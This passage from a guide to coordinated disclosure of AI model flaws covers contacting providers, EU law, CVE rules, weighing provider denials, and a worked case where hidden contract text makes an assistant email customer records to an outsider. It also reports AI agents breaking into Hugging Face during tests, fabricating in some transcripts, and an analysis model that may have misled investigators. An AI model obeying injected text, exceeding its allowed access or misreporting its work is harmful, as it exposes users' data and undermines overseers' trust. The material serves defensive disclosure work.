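They would prefer an independent body that notified every affected developer at once, under one limited embargo. CERT/CC already works this way for software, and they see FLARE-AI, which can send reports to CERT/CC, as a first step. However, each additional recipient could leak the details. A coordinator can reduce this risk by telling most recipients only the kind of flaw and the affected models, and giving the working prompts only to those who agree to keep them private.

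### The search for a contact, in order

The coordinator can complete the first four steps below in an hour or two. It should note the date of each contact attempt and the address used.

1. Read the company's security.txt file and check that it hasn't expired. The one on Anthropic's site is valid until 31 December 2026. A copy of OpenAI's file from April 2025 lists Bugcrowd, the company's disclosure policy and a direct email address.
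2. Read the published policy, including the exclusions. At Anthropic, the address for reports about model behaviour appears just after the list of things the policy doesn't cover.
3. Look up the company among the CVE Program's numbering authorities, the organisations that may assign CVE identifiers, which list a contact for reports. OpenAI (2025) is one, and aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It won't assign an identifier for a jailbreak or hallucination, and generally won't for a flaw on its own servers, but its staff may know who should receive the report.
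4. Try the bounty platform, after checking that its terms leave the coordinator free to publish. If they don't, the coordinator can ask the platform's staff to pass on a request for contact without submitting the flaw.
5. Write to people at the company whom the coordinator or its partners already know. The first message needs only the general type of flaw and a request for the right colleague, so a wrong guess won't expose the attack.
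6. Ask another CSIRT for help, preferably the national team in the provider's home country. It may have a contact, and a company that ignores a foreign coordinator may answer its own government.
7. If nobody replies, send the company a draft of the advisory with a publication date, and publish on that date.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day deadline for publication, whether or not the vendor has a patch, so a vendor can't stop publication by failing to reply. Before publishing, CERT/CC tells affected vendors its plans and will negotiate a different date if necessary. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* advises reporters who plan to publish on their own to send an unresponsive vendor the draft first.

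CERT/CC is inconsistent about when the 45 days begin. Its disclosure policy counts from the initial report, but its guidance for vendors counts from its first attempt to contact them. Suppose the report on the leaking assistant arrived on 16 September and the coordinator, after two weeks of testing, first wrote to the provider on 1 October. Publication would fall on 31 October under the first rule and 15 November under the second. A coordinator that has to test a model before contacting anyone should give the provider an exact publication date in its first message.

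CERT/CC may publish earlier or later in circumstances such as active exploitation, an especially serious or trivial threat, or a flaw that requires a change to an established standard. A jailbreak that reliably produces weapon-making instructions is a good candidate for delay, since publishing it could help an attacker while the provider does nothing. But delaying indefinitely would be a mistake, because the flaw would then stay secret for as long as the provider didn't respond.

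The coordinator can instead publish a note that leaves out the attack. Only the provider can patch a hosted model, but its customers can reduce their exposure. For the leaking assistant, the coordinator could advise companies to switch off the email tool or require approval for every message. Customers may be able to do little about a weapons jailbreak, so the coordinator might reasonably brief governments before publishing even a general warning.

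### Who has to provide a contact in Europe

Article 12 of the European Union's NIS 2 Directive requires each member state to designate one of its CSIRTs as a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 17 October 2024. If either side asks, the designated team acts as an intermediary between the person who reports a flaw and the manufacturer or provider. Its tasks include finding and contacting the companies concerned, helping the reporter, and negotiating the publication date. It must accept anonymous reports and follow them up diligently.

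Article 12 covers services as well as products, so the reporter in the invented case, who tested from Germany, could report the leaking assistant to the German coordinator. If the flaw could have a significant impact in several member states, their coordinators are to cooperate where appropriate. But the directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and the hidden line in the contract fits this definition much better than a chatbot's bad medical advice. Article 12 also does not give the coordinator the power to make a provider reply.

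The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers instead. From 11 December 2027, they must have a coordinated disclosure policy, give an address for reporting vulnerabilities, and name a single point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to notify the designated CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation.

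A model that customers can reach only through a website or an API probably falls outside the act. The act applies to "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software sold or supplied on the EU market. Remote data processing counts as part of a product only if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer developed it or is responsible for its development.

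The same model could therefore come under the act through its provider's own app. If the provider offers a phone app that can't answer questions without the model, the servers behind the app plausibly count as part of the product. If an unrelated company builds an app on the model's API, that company has duties for its app, but the model would usually fall outside the act because the company didn't develop it.

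Open weights are harder to classify under the act. It defines software as computer code, while a file of weights consists mostly of numbers. It also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A coordinator handling a flaw in an open-weight model therefore shouldn't count on the original developer being legally required to provide a contact. It may do better to approach a company that sells a product containing the model, since that company will need a reporting address by December 2027.

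## Whether to accept the provider's own validation

On 12 October, the provider in the invented case replies to the coordinator. Its logs show that the dummy customer record did leak in 6 of the reporter's 20 sessions on 14 September, when the alias she used pointed to a version from August. The company switched the alias to a newer version on 21 September. Its engineers have since run the contract 20 times on that version without a leak, and they consider the matter closed.

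The coordinator tested the newer version on 28 September and saw 4 leaks in 60 runs. In its letter, the provider admits the flaw on one version and denies it on another, and the coordinator must decide how much to believe each statement.

### The case for relying on the provider

The provider can answer questions that an outsider can only guess at. Before the letter arrived, the coordinator did not know why the reporter's leak rate was so much higher than its own. The logs show that the two tests reached different versions, which probably explains the difference. The provider's engineers can also read the full system prompt, see which filters ran, and switch one off to find out whether the leak comes back. At DEF CON, participants could not see the lax WildGuard setting that made jailbreaks easier, but McGregor and colleagues found it because they had access to the whole set-up.

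The provider has to repair the flaw, which usually means reproducing it first. If the provider will do that promptly and honestly, two weeks of testing by the coordinator only delay the fix and take time from other cases.

Coordinators already accept vendors' validation of flaws in ordinary software. CERT/CC treats a vendor's confirmation as enough to make a report credible, and Idaho National Laboratory asks the vendor to validate a claim before it considers doing its own testing. An analyst who receives a report about an industrial controller may not have one to test. A coordinator that relies on vendors to validate flaws in power station equipment needs a reason to treat chatbot providers differently.

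### The case against

One reason is that other people can check what a vendor says about ordinary software. If the router manufacturer denies the password flaw, any owner can type 300 characters and see what happens. The risk of exposure discourages false denials even when nobody runs the test. With a hosted model, the provider holds the only copy. It could repair the leak and then truthfully report that it can't reproduce the problem.

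The provider may also benefit from a finding of "not reproducible", which spares it a repair, a bounty payment and awkward questions from customers. This incentive can affect the result even if nobody lies. An engineer with a long queue may give up on a vague report after five attempts, when she would have kept going if she had wanted to find the bug.

Even when both sides agree on what the model did, the provider can say that the behaviour is intended, since it usually wrote the policy the behaviour allegedly breaks, or that the model is making mistakes at its normal rate. Cattell and colleagues worry that vendors could reject valid reports on "unverifiable statistical grounds" in this way. They are equally worried about reports that look damning but reveal no real flaw. Telling valid reports from misleading ones can require a view of the system's overall performance, which only the provider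 has. The coordinator may therefore be unable to tell whether a rejection is right, though a rejection alone is not a sign of bad faith.

### Admissions and denials

These arguments apply much more to denials than to admissions. Admitting a flaw brings a company work and embarrassment, so it has little reason to admit one that isn't real.

Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that half of the reports a coordinator receives describe real flaws. Providers admit 60% of the real ones and deny the other 40%. They wrongly admit 2% of the false ones, perhaps by confusing two cases, and deny 98%. The chance that a flaw is real is then:

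- after an admission, 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02), or about 97%
- after a denial, 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.98), or about 29%

If a provider admits a flaw, the flaw is almost certainly real, but if the provider denies it, there is still nearly a one-in-three chance that it is real. The chance that a denied flaw is real depends mostly on the share of real flaws that providers deny. If providers denied only 5% of real flaws, that chance would be about 5%, and coordinators could safely rely on a denial. A coordinator can estimate this share for each provider from past cases in which it later learned whether the flaw was real.

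The provider's denial in the invented case is weak for another reason. If the newer version leaks at a rate of 4 in 60 runs, a set of 20 runs will show no leak about 25% of the time, so the provider's result is compatible with the coordinator's. The four messages in the outside mailbox already show that the newer version can leak. If the provider had instead seen no leaks in 300 runs, chance would be a very poor explanation. The two sides would almost certainly have tested different systems and would need to find the difference.

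Providers also give answers that are neither a plain yes nor a plain no.

| The provider's answer | What it is worth | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| "We reproduced it" | Strong evidence that the behaviour occurs on the version tested | Which version, on what date, in how many runs |
| "It does that, but we intended it" | Strong evidence of the behaviour, and only an opinion about the policy | Which published policy allows it, and since when |
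| "We could not reproduce it" | Anything from almost nothing to strong evidence, depending on the test | The run count, version, settings and exact input |
| "It no longer happens" | Weak evidence of a fix | What changed, when, and whether it ever happened |
| "It is out of scope" | No evidence about the behaviour | Whether anyone tested it |

A provider can honestly deny a flaw that exists, as Anthropic's slow search for its 2025 faults showed. An admission can also mislead, usually by covering less than the report did. The provider in the example confirmed the leak only on the August version, which made it sound like a past problem. An engineer might also reproduce a flaw on an internal copy that lacks the public filters, and so confirm a flaw that no customer can trigger. The coordinator should accept an admission for the version and input it covers, and keep testing the rest.

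### What the CVE rules say

The CVE Program, which maintains the public list of vulnerabilities, faces the same conflict of interest because many of its numbering authorities are suppliers that judge flaws in their own products. The program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August.

These rules also treat admissions and denials differently. If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other numbering authorities should agree. They have no matching duty to agree with a supplier that finds none. But the supplier often decides first, because the authority whose scope fits best must have the first chance to assign an identifier. What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public:

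- **The flaw is public.** The supplier has 72 hours. If it refuses, doesn't answer, or has already announced that it won't assign identifiers for such flaws, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of numbering authorities. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another authority to assign an identifier, no later than 72 hours after learning of the refusal.
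- **The flaw is still private.** If the supplier denies that a vulnerability exists, whoever asked for the identifier has to use the dispute process. If the supplier admits the vulnerability but doesn't want to assign an identifier, a coordinator that is itself a numbering authority with the right scope may assign one.

OpenAI's published refusal to assign identifiers for jailbreaks therefore doesn't settle whether a public jailbreak gets one. Under a rule added in August, a provider can also lose its first chance to decide if it doesn't offer a way to request an identifier without terms that interfere with assigning or publishing one. A provider that accepts requests only under a non-disclosure agreement would probably break this rule, and the coordinator could then request an identifier elsewhere.

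Under the rules, an authority needs "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists and decides for itself what counts as reasonable. The rules don't require independent reproduction, a set number of runs or a minimum success rate. An authority that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign the identifier anyway, so that people can at least discuss the problem. It must not base its decision solely on whether the product uses AI or runs in the cloud.

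The leaking assistant should qualify, since the flaw exposes confidential data and the coordinator has four verified examples. Dangerous medical advice probably wouldn't, because behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A provider could argue that a safety filter is such a technique. A coordinator could answer that a filter is fundamentally ineffective if it fails on every request of a certain form, but the rules set no threshold for how often a filter must fail.

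When the two sides can't agree, either can open a dispute. Under the CVE Program's (2022) procedure, the numbering authority had three business days to acknowledge a dispute and five more to decide it. The loser could appeal to the Root, then to a top-level Root, and finally to a Council of Roots, which could decline to hear the case. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, a second version of this policy has been in force since 2 July 2025, so the current deadlines may differ.

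The 2022 procedure allows a record to be disputed if it lacks enough information for someone to re-create the vulnerability. This rule is reasonable for software, but a provider that has changed its model could use it to dispute an accurate record. The coordinator's best protection is to name the model version and date in the record and save transcripts that support it.

Rejecting a record withdraws it, but a dispute can leave it in place with a "disputed" tag. The numbering authority must explain the disagreement in the record, and members of the programme must show the tag and explanation wherever they display the record. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*. A participant quoted in the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) observed that the programme has no way to block an assignment. If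 a supplier declines to write a record, someone else will write it, and the supplier can then dispute it.

These procedures don't always produce agreement. CVE Board minutes describe a case in which one numbering authority took up a researcher's report against a supplier that was also a numbering authority. MITRE, the non-profit that acts as a top-level Root, put the two authorities in touch. Its first look suggested that they disagreed about whether a vulnerability existed. At another meeting, the Board acknowledged that permanently disputed records remain a problem for the current policy.

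A coordinator can also publish without a CVE identifier. Cattell and colleagues recall that Skylight Cyber, a security company, found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT published a vulnerability note about the discovery, but it received no CVE identifier.

### A provider that judged its own model in public

The DEF CON exercise on OLMo offers a rare view of how a provider decides which reports about its model are valid. Over two days, the panel of judges assessed each report on whether the flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation.

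The panel was not independent. Its members came from the Allen Institute for AI, which made OLMo, and from UL Research Institutes, which worked with Allen Institute staff on OLMo's safety programme. The panel had new documentation written for the event, with deliberately lofty claims, and judged reports against those claims. Panel members also wrote the paper about the exercise. People from Dreadnode and Bugcrowd, which supplied the software, helped out, as did volunteers from the AI Village, which hosted the event. Some volunteers acted as ombudspeople, who took the participants' side and talked them through problems with their reports, but the panel made the decisions.

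The set-up did make it harder for the panel to act unfairly. Dreadnode's system recorded every prompt and answer, so neither side could dispute the model's output. Participants could also object to the panel in person. The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 prize money and changed OLMo's documentation during the event.

The security engineer who began with single-prompt jailbreaks thought each harmful answer proved a flaw. The panel accepted that the answers were real but replied that a few hand-picked failures might reflect only how he had chosen his prompts. Having a neutral party rerun his prompts would not have resolved this, because they disagreed about how much evidence is needed to prove a flaw.

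The second participant, a policy researcher, read the documentation as a claim that OLMo could give legal advice. Another document from the Allen Institute ruled this out, but participants hadn't received it. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and changed the documentation to exclude legal advice.

That outcome usefully warns users, but the panel fixed the flaw by narrowing the policy, and the paper doesn't describe any change that would stop OLMo giving legal advice. A report of the same behaviour a week later would have fallen outside the model's stated purpose. McGregor and colleagues go further and recommend that an organisation which can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. A commercial provider could prohibit the use without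 training the model to refuse it. A coordinator should therefore judge a report against the policy in force when the reporter ran the test, and record any later change separately.

The exercise shows that a provider can judge reports about its own model fairly when it wants to find flaws and everybody can see the same logs. The Allen Institute had joined an event meant to find flaws and had published much of its model openly, and the prize pool was only $10,000. A company whose product earns billions might judge reports less fairly, particularly if it does so in private.

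### Outside investigators with the provider's records

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried a different arrangement in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about what the researchers received and couldn't check.

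Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The main records they received were a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used free API credits worth roughly $400,000.

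OpenAI set many of the limits on the researchers' investigation. It chose the dates they examined, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The researchers couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, although they could ask for more data and often got it.

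OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the description of the scope and terms. In response, METR opened the report with a statement that nothing important to its conclusions is missing unless the report says otherwise. METR admits that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of its edits, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board.

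The first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some repeats, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. METR says the additional visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. Records that a provider selects in good faith can still give investigators an incomplete picture.

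To test how complete the final set was, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It also found that agents had made small-scale fabrications in about 7% of the transcripts, so even complete logs would not be a perfect record of what happened.

The researchers also had too much data to read every transcript themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

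METR was reconstructing one incident, so its work doesn't show whether outsiders could settle a dispute about a success rate. A coordinator's case is usually far smaller, and one person could read twenty sessions in an afternoon. The most useful parts of METR's work to copy are the random check for missing records and the published list of restrictions.

### Checks that make a confirmation testable

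A coordinator with an ordinary case can't expect to spend six days inside the company, but it can ask for details that would expose a poor test. Most of these are easy for the provider to supply.

| Check | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Run counts**, including failed runs and the criterion for success | A denial based on too few attempts, or on a narrower definition of the flaw | An adequate number of runs on the wrong set-up |
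| **Version identifiers**, with dates and active filters | A test on a newer version, or on an internal copy without the public filters | An unrecorded change under the same name |
| **Reworded inputs** held back by the coordinator | A fix that blocks only the examples the provider received | Weaknesses that none of the wordings touch |
| **Observed test sessions** | A damaged input file, a missing tool, or discarded runs | A server prepared specially for the session |
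| **Retained logs** of the reporter's sessions | A false claim that the behaviour never happened, or a change of version between two tests | Records that the provider deleted or left out |

The run count takes the least effort of these and is often the most informative. In the invented case, "we could not reproduce it" seems to contradict the coordinator's result, but "no leaks in 20 runs" does not.

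The coordinator can also send the provider the harmless controls from its first test, along with the original contract, and ask for the complete outputs. One control, a hidden line that asks for an unusual word, worked in 19 of the coordinator's 20 runs. If the word never appears in the provider's summaries, the absence of leaks in its tests means little. The provider can read the hidden lines, so this check is better at catching careless testing than deliberate deception.

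Before the provider starts work on a fix, the coordinator can send it a cryptographic hash of each file of attack wordings being held back. When the coordinator later hands over the files, the provider can check that they match the hashes. This protects the provider from a coordinator that writes new attacks after studying the fix and presents them as old ones.

An observed session can be held over a video call. The provider's engineer shows the version name and the list of tools, loads the coordinator's file and starts the runs, while the analyst keeps a separate count. At the same time, a colleague of the analyst runs the same file from the coordinator's customer account. If the leak appears in the customer account's runs but not in the provider's, the provider may have tested something other than its public product. With a flaw as rare as this one, each side would need well over 20 runs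 for the comparison to be informative.

The provider's logs are most useful if the coordinator can check them against its own records. The coordinator has complete records of its 60 runs, so it can pick 20 at random and ask the provider for the matching log entries. If the provider's logs lacked 6 of the 60 sessions, the sample would include at least one missing session about 92% of the time. The coordinator can also compare the version in each log entry with the version name it received during that run. If everything matches, it has better reason to trust the logs of the reporter's sessions. The reporter should agree before the provider shares those logs, because the sessions belong to her account.

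A coordinator doesn't need every check in every case. If the provider admits the flaw, the version, date and run count are enough. Wordings held back from the provider matter most after it claims a fix, and an observed session is worth arranging when a serious flaw is in dispute. If the provider denies the flaw and refuses to give even a run count, the coordinator should give the denial very little weight and publish that the provider gave no count.

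### A public entry that keeps the observations apart

Suppose the coordinator sends the provider the transcripts of its four leaks. On 5 November, the provider writes that it has fixed the problem with a new filter. The coordinator's second test shows that the filter stops only the wordings the provider had seen. The coordinator could then publish this entry on 15 November:

**Hidden text in a document can make the assistant email customer records to an outsider**

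The leak is partly confirmed and partly fixed. The provider confirms it on the August version, and the coordinator confirms it on the September version, both before and after the provider's fix.

| Who | Date | Version | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 14 September 2026 | August version, according to the provider's logs | 6 leaks in 20 runs |
| Coordinator | 28 September | September version, from the name returned with each answer | 4 leaks in 60 runs with the reporter's file; 8 in 100 with five rewordings |
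| Provider | 12 October | August version | Logs show 6 leaks in the reporter's sessions |
| Provider | 12 October | September version | No leaks in 20 runs |
| Provider | 5 November | September version with a new filter | States that it has fixed the flaw; gave no run count |
| Coordinator | 10 November | September version with the filter | No leaks in 340 runs with wordings the provider had seen; 6 in 60 with wordings it had not |

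**Advice:** Switch off the email tool, or require approval for every message.

The table doesn't combine the counts, because the people who ran the tests used different versions and inputs. It also shows which facts come from only one party. Only the provider's logs connect the reporter's test to the August version, so the entry lists the provider as the source of that detail.

Other combinations of evidence call for different wording.

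| What happened | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| The provider admits the flaw, and the coordinator ran no test | "The provider confirms this behaviour on the named version. The coordinator has not tested it." |
| The provider denies the flaw, and the coordinator saw nothing | "The coordinator saw no successes in 60 runs. The provider reports none in 20." |
| Both saw the behaviour but disagree about the policy | "Both observed this behaviour. The provider considers it intended." |
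| The provider withdrew the version before anyone else could test it | "The reporter supplied a transcript. This version is no longer testable." |

CERT/CC's vulnerability notes label each vendor's position as Affected, Not Affected or Unknown, and leave room for a statement from the vendor. The labels suit a reader who wants to know whether to install a patch, and they work well when everybody can test the same version of a product.

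For the leaking assistant, "Affected" would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the provider's test had found nothing on the September version. "Not Affected" would be based on 20 runs without a leak, and the coordinator knows it would be wrong. If the coordinator had no evidence of its own, "Unknown" would apply both to a provider that ran 20 tests and to one that never opened the letter. The coordinator can keep the label to help people who scan hundreds of notes, and put the table underneath.

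A CVE record can identify the affected product by version and date, and it has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. If the provider still objected, the numbering authority could add the "disputed" tag with an explanation such as "The supplier reports no leaks in 20 runs on the September version. The coordinator observed 4 in 60 runs."
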